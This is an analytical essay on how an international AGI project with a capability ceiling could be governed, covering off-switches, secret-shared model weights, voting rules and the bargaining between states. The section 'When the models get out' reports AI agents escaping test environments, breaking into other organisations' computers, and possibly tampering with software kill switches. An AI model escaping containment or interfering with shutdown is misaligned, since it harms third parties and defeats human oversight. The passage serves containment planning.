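The table gives rough numbers for this choice. It assumes that the founders decide independently, and that each has a 5% chance per year of trying to stop the project without good reason and a 50% chance of acting when a breach is real. Nobody has measured these figures.

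| Founders needed to stop the project | Yearly chance of an unjustified stop | Chance of stopping a real breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 37% | 99.8% |
| 2 of 9 | 7% | 98% |
| 3 of 9 | 0.8% | 91% |
| 4 of 9 | 0.06% | 75% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.0001% | 25% |

Real governments would consult each other, so the true figures would be less extreme at both ends, but two or three founders still look like a better choice than one or six. An unjustified stop would delay the project, whereas a model above the ceiling might be impossible to take back. It therefore makes sense to let a small minority stop the project but require a large majority to raise the ceiling.

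The switches also have to work when the host doesn't want them to. If a data centre stops only when it receives a signal, soldiers can cut the cable and keep the data centre running. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the data centres should have no connection to outside networks, for security, which rules out any remote shutdown device. In her plan, even the President would have to pass a shutdown order to someone inside. MAGIC would be isolated in the same way, so Forethought's switches are incompatible with MAGIC's security rules as they stand.

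Chips that work only while they hold a valid licence might solve both problems. Hastings-Woodhouse describes this idea, which comes from RAND and is called offline licensing. The founders could issue licences that lasted a week, and their resident staff could carry them in by hand. A host that expelled these staff would have at most a week of computing left. This depends on tamper-resistant hardware, which is still years away.

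The host may refuse shared switches. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" them, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. If the United States owned half and the others destroyed the rest, an American run would take twice as long. That is a much weaker check than shutting down the American half.

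### Weights that six governments must unlock

The other safeguard in Forethought's plan protects models the project has already built. Engineers would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the founders, and at least two-thirds of the founders would have to act together to decrypt them. Forethought suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method of splitting a secret. Because the weights are a very large file, it would be easier to encrypt them once and split only the key, a long random number.

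A small case shows how this works. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The engineer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. One person gets the point (1, 10), another (2, 13), another (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key where x is 0. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic based on remainders, so that the size of the numbers gives nothing away.) To require six people, the engineer uses a curve with more terms:

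f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here, s is the key, and the engineer picks the other coefficients at random. Founder 1 gets f(1), founder 2 gets f(2), and so on up to founder 9. Six points determine the curve and therefore s, while five leave every possible key equally likely.

Two-thirds of nine is six, so six founders must agree to unlock the weights. Any four can block this, because only five would remain. The United States would hold one of the nine shares, whatever its voting power, so it would need five partners. The five English-speaking founders together would be one short. The other four, which Forethought includes because the chip supply chain depends on them, could block use of the model by themselves.

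If four founders lost or destroyed their shares, however, nobody could open the weights again. If a rival power such as China joined later as a tenth equal founder, unlocking would take seven shares, so the other nine founders could do it without China. For the United States and China both to rely on the ceiling, the rules would have to require both to take part in any unlocking.

The lock protects the weights only while they are in storage. Chips need the weights in usable form to run the model, so once six founders have unlocked it, whoever controls the building might be able to copy the weights. Pulling an off-switch would help, because ordinary chip memory empties when the power goes and the host would then need six shares to load the model again, unless it had already made a copy.

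Cryptographic methods exist for computing with a secret that stays divided throughout, but they are far too slow for running frontier models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that a leading such system takes about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take almost 42 hours, and frontier models are much larger. Protected hardware, in which the chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area, adds less than 7% to the cost of running a model. But the founders would then have to trust the hardware's maker, probably an American company, and trust that a government in possession of the chips could not break the seal.

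*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) instead splits the model itself, so that each participant holds and runs only some of its layers and no single place has the whole model. Participants also keep altering their parts in matching ways, so that pieces an attacker collected at different times would not fit together. Applied to the project, this would leave a host with only the pieces in its own data centres. However, the method was designed for volunteers and companies who pool their computers, and it relies on most of them being honest. An attacker might also rebuild the missing pieces from what it had seen, so the protection lasts only as long as this takes too much computing power, and a host with half the project's chips would have a lot.

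### If the host seizes everything and trains again

Suppose both safeguards work on the day the host takes over. Foreign inspectors leave, the other founders withhold their shares, and nobody has copied the weights. The host still has the buildings, half the project's chips and its own citizens on the staff, who know how they built the last model.

If the project had 3 million H100-equivalents, the host's half could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a day at the rate Scher and colleagues assume. Training a model on the scale of Grok 4 would take four days, or about six weeks if the disruption cut output to a tenth. Training a model with 100 times as much compute would take a little over a year at full output. That could fall to about four weeks if the host were the United States and also took over every other AI chip on its territory, assuming the country has 75% of the world's stock and could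 make all the chips work together.

Dividing the weights therefore delays the host by days or months, depending on how far the project has gone. The off-switches matter more, because they limit what the host can do next. But switches on the project's own chips would not affect the far larger number of chips in ordinary data centres. To make a seizure pointless, the founders would need the licensing system, or inspectors with the power to disable equipment, at big data centres throughout the host country. Few governments would agree to that, and the United States has the most to lose from it.

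The other founders would have some ways to retaliate. Any six of the eight remaining founders could still unlock the existing model and run it in the data centres outside the host country, while the host would have to spend months building a replacement. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could also cut off the host's supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, though this would take years to have much effect.

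In 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed plants in several nations for the same reason, and predicted that a seizure would be a clear warning of war. This arrangement could deter a seizure but not undo one. With AI, a similar arrangement would not preserve the ceiling after a seizure either. If the remaining founders responded by building stronger models of their own, they would restart the race that the project was supposed to prevent.

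### Guarding one site

In the earlier comparison of breach risks, a single site was much safer than five laboratories, unless merging left as many insiders or drew more attackers. Forethought adds that one very large project could have more weak points than several small ones, and that hostile states might attack it sooner, before its defences were ready. It does not settle whether merging would improve security overall, but it thinks centralising would do more to keep models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have more reason to try.

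Public backing does make a difference. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. But governments could give that help to several laboratories, so this finding is not an argument for having just one.

International membership makes the guards' job harder, because every member's resident staff are also potential spies. Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC monitor its scientists' private lives, threaten those who leaked secrets with prison, and vet its research before sharing it even with member countries. They suggest that many countries could take part in the moratorium while only a few took part in the most advanced research. This would reduce leaks, but it would also prevent most members from watching the research that might break the ceiling. Inspectors could see test results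 and compute logs without seeing the methods, which would preserve most of the scrutiny but make it easier for a clever cheat to hide a violation.

A disaster at a single site could also destroy the only copy of the project's work. The project could keep encrypted spare copies in every founding country, and a thief would need six shares of the key to open one. The working copy would remain the most vulnerable, and Hastings-Woodhouse advises planning for crisis diplomacy with whoever steals it. She also advises planning for an attempted takeover by people inside the project, which might require an emergency shutdown or troops.

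### When the models get out

Guards and switches mostly deal with people, but the project would also have to contain its own models, and the record from 2026 is discouraging. Leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. In some cases, staff had set up the environment wrongly. In at least one case, the victim made the break-in public before the developer had worked out that its own agents were responsible.

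These companies were working at commercial speed, and an isolated laboratory with no customers would close off the routes these agents took. But a public laboratory's engineers would also make configuration mistakes, and its models would be at least as capable. Isolation is never complete, because staff have to bring data in and take results out. An agent that got out could copy itself to computers that the project could not shut down.

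An isolated project would also be less likely to hear about a failure from a victim, so someone inside would have to monitor its connections. This should not be the team running the tests, which would be the least likely to suspect its own set-up. Resident inspectors could do it along with their other work. They would also need a physical way to cut the power, because a model that could break into other organisations' computers might be able to interfere with a software-controlled switch.

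## Dividing control: votes, legitimacy and concentrated power

The founding treaty of a single project must specify who decides when the ceiling rises, who builds the models and who may use them. Governments can give every member one vote or give some members more votes than others. Their choice affects which countries join, because a powerful state that expects to be outvoted can stay out.

### Equal votes, weighted votes and vetoes

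In the decades after the Second World War, about 45% of international organisations decided by majority with one vote per state, 35% required unanimity, and 20% used weighted voting. These figures come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review based partly on conversations with language models, although its main findings trace back to published scholarship.

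Unanimity protects each state from being outvoted, but it slows decisions. Majority voting is faster but deters states that expect to be in the minority. Weighted voting attracts powerful states, but weaker members tend to comply less with the results. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find every major system unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of combining efficient decisions with protection for each member's interests, and only secondarily to the behaviour of great powers.

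Large states have usually accepted equal votes only in bodies with little power over them. Each country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, but powerful countries expected to be outvoted and made sure that its resolutions would not be binding. The International Seabed Authority also gives each member one vote, but it issues rules and licences for deep-sea mining. Its members refused to weight their votes, and the United States never joined. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic distress, gives larger economies more votes. Amending its charter takes 85% of the votes, and only the United States has enough to block an amendment alone.

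The IAEA is a partial exception, since it has equal votes and the United States belongs to it. But 13 of the 35 seats on its board go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency can only report violations to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do. An AI project with power over data centres and training runs would have more authority over its members than the IAEA does, so the United States would almost certainly want weighted votes or a veto.

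Strict voting rules hinder a ceiling less than they hinder most policies. The Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen and the agreement of all five permanent members, which Forethought describes as "gridlock by default". If the ceiling stays in place until members vote to raise it, gridlock keeps it there. But the compute cap on outsiders has to fall as methods improve, and gridlock would leave it too high. A treaty could require broad agreement to raise the project's limit but only a simple majority to lower the cap on everyone else.

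### Intelsat's first terms

Forethought modelled its plan on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) explains why the United States shared control of a network it could have built alone. The US government wanted a Cold War success that reached poor countries, and it expected the telephone company AT&T to build a private monopoly that served only rich ones. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with a mandate to work with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim terms for Intelsat.

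*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) set each member's votes equal to its quota, the percentage of the estimated $200 million cost it had agreed to pay. Members were to try for unanimity and otherwise decide by a majority of votes cast. On fourteen important matters, including budgets, contracts, launches and the type of satellite, a proposal needed supporters whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's by at least 12.5 percentage points.

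The United States began with about 61% of the votes, and an important decision needed 12.5 points more than that, or 73.5%. The other members had 39% between them and could pass nothing without the United States. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% together, so the United States also needed the support of at least one European state. If members remained deadlocked for 60 days over the main decisions on the first satellites, the margin dropped to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply. The European governments could therefore delay the first network but not stop it.

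Forethought gives the opening US share as 60.1% and says it could never fall below 50.5%, but these figures don't fit together. New members could take no more than 17% of the votes in total, and existing members gave up votes in proportion. The US share could therefore fall to 83% of its starting level:

60.1 × 0.83 = 49.9, while 61 × 0.83 = 50.6.

With an opening share of 60.1%, the United States would eventually have lost its majority. A floor of 50.5% implies that it started with nearly 61%.

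In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. This might mean the allies were content, or that they saw little reason to force votes they were sure to lose.

### What happened when Intelsat's terms expired

The other members accepted these terms in return for a promise to renegotiate them. Under the interim agreement, Intelsat's committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months. The members hoped to have the new terms in force by January 1970. They agreed the text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, three years late. The old terms stayed in force until then, so the delay prolonged an arrangement that favoured the United States.

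The new treaty, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), created an Assembly of Parties in which each state had one vote and important decisions needed two-thirds of those voting. The Assembly decided on treaty amendments and a few other matters, but mostly gave opinions and recommendations. A Board of Governors with votes weighted by use managed the system, and the treaty arrangements capped the US share at 40%. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979.

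A 40% share of the votes is normally enough to block a proposal that needs two thirds. But the board could also pass a proposal if all but three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes, so the United States needed at least three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking one. A single project could use the same rule to prevent its largest member from having a permanent veto, although it would be safer to keep the veto over any decision to raise the capability ceiling.

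Intelsat is a much weaker precedent for an exclusive project. It had a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade, and its permanent treaty still aimed at a single global system. But members could set up separate systems, and the Assembly could only make recommendations about them. Domestic networks began to compete in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Governments privatised Intelsat in 2001, after the Cold War had ended and rich countries had stopped supporting it. The interim agreement had also let any member leave on three months' notice. This was harmless for satellites, but a country that left an AI project on those terms could start a forbidden training run three months later.

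The United States accepted renegotiation because it expected its technical lead to shrink anyway and cared most about the early decisions. Forethought concedes that it might refuse the same bargain for AI if it expected its lead to grow. The other members would also face the risk that control of the world's strongest AI systems in 2040 might help the United States resist demands for a new treaty. Its control of the satellites in 1969 gave it little help in doing so.

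### What 52% of the votes would buy

Forethought's plan, by the philosopher William MacAskill, would divide ownership of the project among four groups. The United States would get 52%, and the other eight founders 15% between them. States in good standing, those that keep to the ban and do not attack members, would share 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, and companies would have no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority and major ones two-thirds.

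With 52% of the vote, the United States could pass any ordinary decision alone and block any major one, which would need two-thirds. To pass a major decision, it would need another 14.7 points. The other eight founders would have 15, so the nine together could pass it with 67%. Even if China bought the whole 23% and every state in good standing voted with it, their 33% could not block the founders.

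These figures assume that countries buy all the shares on sale. If companies buy c percentage points, those shares drop out of the vote and the US share becomes

52 / (100 − c).

The United States' share of the votes reaches two-thirds when c is 22. If companies bought the whole 23%, it would have 52/77, or 67.5%, of the votes and could pass major decisions alone. It could probably do so from the start, because the plan would sell the shares in stages and unsold shares presumably carry no votes.

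The plan also does not make clear whether the 10% of shares reserved for states in good standing carries votes. Votes go with equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which good standing does not require. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would get board seats. Even India, with over a sixth of the world's people, would receive only about 0.9% from the reserved shares if every country were in good standing.

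| Who owns the remaining shares | Total votes | US share | Extra points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all 23 points | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| Countries and companies buy half each | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7 |
| Companies buy all 23, or nobody has bought any yet | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Countries buy all 23, but the reserved 10 carry no votes | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Companies buy all 23, and the reserved 10 carry no votes | 67 | 77.6% | None |

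MacAskill's main text includes a further safeguard that works in every row of the table. Major decisions would also need the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. This looks like an oversight in what he presents as unfinished work, but it matters because the treaty is what governments would sign.

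Without the founders' consent, the checks in the draft are very weak at the start. If the reserved shares carry votes, the United States would lose its two-thirds of the votes as soon as other countries bought more than one percentage point. Until then, it could use its two-thirds to make major decisions, such as admitting members, excluding those countries, or amending the treaty to change the voting rules.

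Intelsat's 1964 rule would have prevented this. It required a margin above the largest member's own votes, so that member always needed partners, however large its share grew. With 67.5% of the votes, the United States would still have needed 12.5 points from other members. Governments could also cap the US vote at 52% of the votes cast, regardless of who bought the other shares.

A ceiling would depend even more on which decisions count as major. Neither of MacAskill's lists of major decisions includes starting a larger training run. The draft does require a two-thirds vote to adopt a scaling policy, which sets rules for when the project may move to more capable models, but ordinary votes could then decide how to apply those rules. The project could also change the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold for outsiders, which the draft does not list as a major decision either. Under the draft, the United States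 could probably change the limits on both the project and outsiders with its own votes, at least within the scaling policy. To enforce a ceiling, governments would have to make any increase in either limit count as a major decision.

A country's share of the votes can differ greatly from its power over the result, as Lockwood Payton notes in work on voting in international organisations. In MacAskill's plan, the United States could have 52% of the votes, leaving the other members with 48% and no power over ordinary decisions. At ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, the EU has 45.6% of the votes, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States have 9.1% each. The EU needs one partner for a simple majority, and the other six can outvote it if they all agree. The EU's share is only about six points smaller than the American share in MacAskill's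 plan, but that is enough to give the other members power over ordinary decisions.

### The objection from concentrated power

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explicitly limits other countries' control. Its central idea is to give them meaningful influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States run the project day to day. That makes the plan more acceptable to Washington but raises the question of what might happen if an American leader misused the project.

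In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one government-backed project with several regulated ones. They argue that a single project would control more resources than any one of several projects. Without competitors, it would have no rivals to expose its wrongdoing and would lose a commercial reason to show that its models served the public rather than their developer.

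Customers would also lose out, since a monopoly has much less reason than competing companies to sell better products to more people at lower prices. Hadshar and Davidson think this could greatly weaken everyone outside the project, because they expect future AI systems to give their users far more ability to act than today's chatbots do.

Their third concern is the project's relationship with the state. Any leading AI developer will probably work closely with the US government, but officials have limited time and there is only one President, so a single project would probably become much more closely tied to the government than any one of several projects could. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and neither would remain independent enough to resist the other. A small group that controlled both could find it easier to carry out a coup. The group could keep the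 strongest systems for itself, since no competitor would force it to sell them, and no other developer would have comparable systems to resist with.

Several projects would also try more approaches to safety. Competitors have reasons to publish safety research and to look for faults in each other's systems, and Hausenloy and colleagues admitted that centralising safety research could slow it down. But rivals may cut corners to get ahead. Hadshar and Davidson do not know which effect would be stronger, but they see the possible benefits of competition as a reason to think racing between Western companies is less harmful than it first appears.

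Hadshar and Davidson conclude, with a lot of uncertainty, that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They accept that its designers could require it to let companies adapt and sell its models, limit its ties to the government, and bar it from political lobbying or buying media companies. But these limits would last only as long as the people in charge respected them, whereas competitors put pressure on a company whether it likes it or not. Hadshar and Davidson say they have seen no convincing account of what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the limits.

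A worldwide ban concentrates power further in one respect, because it removes Chinese competitors as well as Western ones. A ceiling helps by limiting how strong the project's models can become. But if the ceiling were near human level, the project could still run huge numbers of capable AI workers while everyone else had to use much weaker models. If governments set a lower cap on models outside the project, the ceiling is safer from a covert project, but whoever controls the official project gains a larger advantage.

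One of Hadshar and Davidson's remedies shows the conflict. They suggest that a leading project could be required to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Buyers would be about two years behind if methods improve threefold a year, or about 15 months behind if they improve sixfold. These sales would spread power widely, but buyers could train the models further, and a thief could steal them from any buyer. Selling access to models that stay in the project's data centres would protect the ceiling better, but the project could then cut off a customer at any time.

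Hadshar and Davidson say they would be more favourable to a single project if it were the only way to keep model weights secure, if regulation could not stop Western companies from racing, or if the merger gave the United States a longer lead over China. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks AI takeover much more likely could accept their argument about power and still prefer one project, provided that the monopoly reduced the risk of takeover.

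### Whether partner states would be a check

MacAskill replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member fears that the others might disempower it and so will demand checks. He adds that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader is much less likely to want that than a leader picked at random.

The second reason holds only if the median leader decides. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine founders' leaders has an independent 10% chance of wanting to use the project to seize power. If each had one vote, at least five would have to want this, and the chance of that is about 0.09%. If the United States has 52% of the votes, its leader alone can decide ordinary matters, and the chance is 10%. Under the founders' consent rule, an American leader with such plans would still need five of the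 other eight to agree to any major decision, and the chance that at least five shared those plans is about 0.04%.

The real risk under the consent rule would be higher than this, because the founders would not decide independently. Most of them rely on the United States for defence, and their leaders might give in to its pressure even if they did not share its aims. Even so, almost all of the protection in MacAskill's argument comes from the consent rule, and very little from the weighted votes.

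His first reason has better support. Intelsat's European members negotiated as a group and won the 12.5-point rule, then a US share capped at 40%. But they lacked the technology to build a rival system, so in 1964 they took the best deal available, and they won the cap only after several years. Research on the voting rules of international organisations gives no general reason to expect democracies to insist on more equal terms. A 2015 study by Blake and Payton of about 300 organisations, cited in Forethought's overview, found that the founders' level of democracy had no significant effect on the voting rule.

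American allies have more to bargain with on AI than they had on satellites, because the United States depends on Dutch lithography machines and other foreign supplies for its chips. That leverage would shrink if the United States built its own supply chain or already had enough chips to go ahead without them. Allies would therefore need to get the consent rule into the founding treaty rather than rely on a later renegotiation.

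Votes also matter only while the host obeys the result. If it stopped doing so, the other founders would have to rely on the off-switches and divided weights.

### Who is left out

The nine founders have about 750 million people, roughly 9% of the world's population, and would hold 67% of the equity. None of them is an African, Latin American or South Asian country. If the reserved 10% went only to other countries, the United States would have more than a hundred times as much equity per person as those countries.

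MacAskill calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible way to put any international limits on AGI, assuming that the project needs the United States and that Washington would refuse a smaller share. He chose the English-speaking founders because they already share intelligence, and the other four for their place in the chip supply chain. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to increase the chance that China will join later, though Taiwan could invest under the name Chinese Taipei.

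States outside the project would get a share of the profits, cheap access to some of its models, and promises not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. These are real benefits, but their governments would have no say in whether to raise the ceiling, a decision that would affect their citizens as much as anyone else. A government that objected could only give up its good standing and lose the benefits.

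How much this matters depends on how powerful the project might become. A companion note in the series, *AGI and World Government*, argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved quickly enough. It therefore recommends temporary arrangements and credible reassurances for countries outside the project. A ceiling would make the project less likely to gain that much power while it held, but members voting on whether to raise the ceiling would also be deciding whether to accept that risk.

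An organisation with few members can still look legitimate to those members. The overview cites a survey of about 1,000 delegates from some 50 international organisations, who rated regional bodies as more legitimate than global ones and thought that consensus rules made bodies worse at solving problems. But the delegates were rating organisations their own countries belonged to, so the survey is weak evidence of how a country would see a project that excluded it and claimed the right to forbid its AI research.

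### Compared with an American or a UN project

MacAskill compares his plan with a project run by the United States alone. The international version would restrain any one country, be more legitimate, and make formal sharing of the benefits more likely. It could also have a longer lead over competitors, since the members would pool their resources. But he expects it to be more bureaucratic, and more people would have to keep its secrets. Delay matters less under a ceiling than in a race, but bureaucracy could still do harm if it let a badly run laboratory make a serious mistake.

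Without the consent rule, much of the difference between the two versions would disappear. The United States would make the ordinary decisions in both, and it could also make the major ones in the international version until other countries bought enough shares. The remaining differences would be data centres abroad, shared profits and foreign staff who could see what was happening. MacAskill has become more hesitant since writing the note, because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment and that AI's improvement of its own software will have a smaller effect.

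He thinks a UN project would be more legitimate than his own and more likely to include China, which could reduce the danger of a race or a war. It would also be harder to create, involve more concessions to authoritarian governments, and risk stalemate in the Security Council. The United States made the same judgement about satellites. Within a month of the 1962 law that created COMSAT, it decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations, because it feared that the Soviet Union would deliberately delay the talks and expected developing countries to want one vote per nation.

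Unlike a club of nine, the Security Council could issue a resolution that binds every state, including those that never signed the treaty. That is close to what a ban on AI development outside the project needs. But each permanent member could veto enforcement against itself, and the permanent members include the United States and China, the two countries a ceiling most needs to restrain. Baruch tried and failed to remove this problem in 1946.

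Including China matters more for a ceiling than for MacAskill's plan. His project would aim to stay well ahead of any country that did not join, whereas a project to hold the world at a fixed level would need China to accept and trust the ceiling. China would have little reason to do so with a buyer's share of at most 23% and no power to stop the nine founders from raising the limit. Requiring both American and Chinese consent, as for unlocking the weights, would fix that, but other countries' votes would count for less.

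MAGIC, by contrast, would let any country join. Broad membership would give more countries a voice and make it harder to call the ban a rich countries' monopoly. If all 193 UN members joined with one vote each, a two-thirds decision would need 129 votes, and MacAskill's nine founders would have fewer than 5% of the total. The Seabed Authority tried to solve a similar problem by dividing its council into four chambers, including one for large consumers of minerals and one for large investors in mining. A decision needs two-thirds of the whole council, and a majority in any chamber can block it. The United States still stayed out, so separate chambers for countries with the most chips would probably not be enough to bring it into MAGIC.

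ITER's rules might be acceptable to rival powers. Its seven members include the United States, China, Russia and India, and the United States accepted 9.1% of the votes. Members must agree unanimously on the budget, amendments, new members and several other matters, so each can veto the decisions it cares about most. These terms were easier to accept because ITER has no monopoly and its reactor threatens nobody. On an AI project, the same rules would let any one member block a change to the ceiling or hold up the budget, including the money for inspections.

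## Getting governments and companies to join

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has proposed a shared laboratory with a ban on AI development outside it. Governments, and the companies whose work the project would take over, would join only if they expected to do better inside than outside. A ceiling complicates the bargaining, because the obvious thing to offer new members is a share in ever stronger AI, which the project would hold back.

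### The United States

The United States would give up the most because it is ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American ones. It estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they could not copy proven methods and learn from the outputs of American models. Under a worldwide ceiling, American developers would stop first and the others would catch up. The US government would also have to admit foreign inspectors and take the most valuable work away from its own companies.

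In Forethought's plan for a US-led project, MacAskill lists what other countries could offer in return. They could share the cost. Their researchers might be more willing to help if the result did not leave one country wholly dominant, and Americans who would hesitate to work for a purely national government project might accept the strict security rules of an international one. Allies could give the project priority for advanced chips, press manufacturers to expand, and refuse to supply countries that broke the ban. Foreign partners would also make it harder for one American leader to misuse the technology.

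The appeal of sharing costs depends heavily on how expensive AI becomes. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. His plan sets aside 10% of the equity for states that keep to the ban, presumably free of charge, so if every other share were sold, the United States would pay 58% of the cost for its 52% stake. That would save it about $420 billion on a $1 trillion run. On the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading run in 2028, it would save less than $3 billion, a poor reason to share control. A project that stopped near human level might never need a trillion-dollar run.

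MacAskill lists more drastic ways to put pressure on the United States. Allies could withhold chips and chipmaking machines, or sell them to China instead. They could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival programme. They could also buy up chips and release them only to an international project. The most extreme measures he mentions are cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war.

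He concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but he thinks they might not need to be very credible, because his plan asks little of the United States, which would still control most of what happens. A capability ceiling would ask far more, because an American president would have to halt the country's leading industry. The threats would therefore have to be believable, and a country that depends on American troops for its defence would find it hard to make them so.

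The ceiling would not hold without the United States, which has about three quarters of the world's AI compute and could keep developing more capable AI on its own.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. He also said that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful". Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, cited a White House official who said the United States would press the G20, the group of large economies, not to set up new AI oversight bodies. A shared laboratory with inspectors would be much larger than any body the G20 was likely to create.

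### China

China would have to give foreigners access to data centres with military links, let outsiders see its research and accept limits that the Communist Party did not control. Under Forethought's plan, it would get little in return. It could buy shares but would not be a founder, because MacAskill presumes the United States would refuse to let it be one.

Brundage argues that a joint project would help any country worried about a rival. As the project grew, the rival's military AI would become a smaller fraction of the world's AI, so the country would be less exposed to attack and could therefore spend less on its own military AI.

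A ceiling would give countries behind the leader a reason to join that neither plan offers, because the leader would stop advancing. A country six months behind might value a freeze that let it catch up more than a minority share in an American project. The prospect of others catching up also makes a ceiling hard to sell in Washington.

China also has means of pressure. It dominates the supply of several minerals that American industry needs. It had suspended a ban on exporting three of them, gallium, germanium and antimony, to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The wider trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027. China has used its control of these minerals as leverage in disputes over chips and could do the same in bargaining over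 AI.

If China stayed out of the project, it would keep building its own chip industry. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could get with a licence, as they tried to build their own supply. He added that they were probably many years behind. Brundage expects the gap in chips to narrow over several years, though he calls this speculative. If he is right, China will demand more in return for joining.

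The United States might avoid this negotiation by slowing down on its own. The ChinaTalk analysis argues that it could do so and probably keep its lead, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. If American laboratories held back each new model for six months, for example, their rivals would lose about six months of new models to learn from. This may be right about a slowdown, but it doesn't help much with a ceiling. If American developers stopped entirely at some level, Chinese developers would take at least six or seven months to reach it, and probably longer without anyone to follow, but nothing would then stop them from going past it.

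### Allies that make the chips and the machines

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany have more influence over AI than their own laboratories would give them, because the chip supply chain depends on their companies. They would lose sales by joining, because they would have to refuse customers outside the agreement. In Forethought's plan, they would get founding seats, a share of the profits, and large, predictable demand for their products. If they stayed out, they would probably have no say over American AI, which MacAskill thinks is the main reason for any country to join.

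He advises them to form a coalition before they talk to Washington, because a group can bargain for real checks that a single ally could not get. Instead, on 15 November 2026, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, a security framework for AI supply chains. VOA lists the signatories as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, and the text calls for joint action against "economic coercion" and "supply chain disruptions".

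Five of MacAskill's nine proposed founders signed the declaration. Canada, New Zealand, Germany and the Netherlands, the home of ASML, did not. The signatories said nothing about who should build frontier AI or how capable it may become. Japan and South Korea have therefore committed to a US-led supply chain without getting a vote on the AI it supports. If either threatened to cut off American chipmakers until it got one, Washington could call that the sort of disruption the declaration condemns. The Netherlands and Germany are freer to make such a threat, though neither government has suggested that it would.

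China also objected to the declaration. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said the country opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI and the division of countries along ideological lines. A laboratory founded by the United States and eight of its allies, with the power to forbid Chinese training runs, would fit that description far better than a supply-chain pact does.

### Everyone else

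Most countries cannot train a frontier model today, so they would lose little from a ban now, but they would give up the chance to train one later, when it is cheaper. Besides money and model access, Forethought's draft treaty offers states that keep to the ban a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", which it does not define. States that broke the ban would lose all AI-related trade.

Broad membership would help enforce a ceiling even though most members would have tiny AI industries. A small state outside the agreement could rent land and power to a covert project, and inspectors would have no right to enter.

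Middle-sized economies also have leverage over companies that want their customers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU states make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release safety tests and independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed greater coordination and an international AI agency. Conditions on sales would not affect a model that a company or an army kept for its own use.

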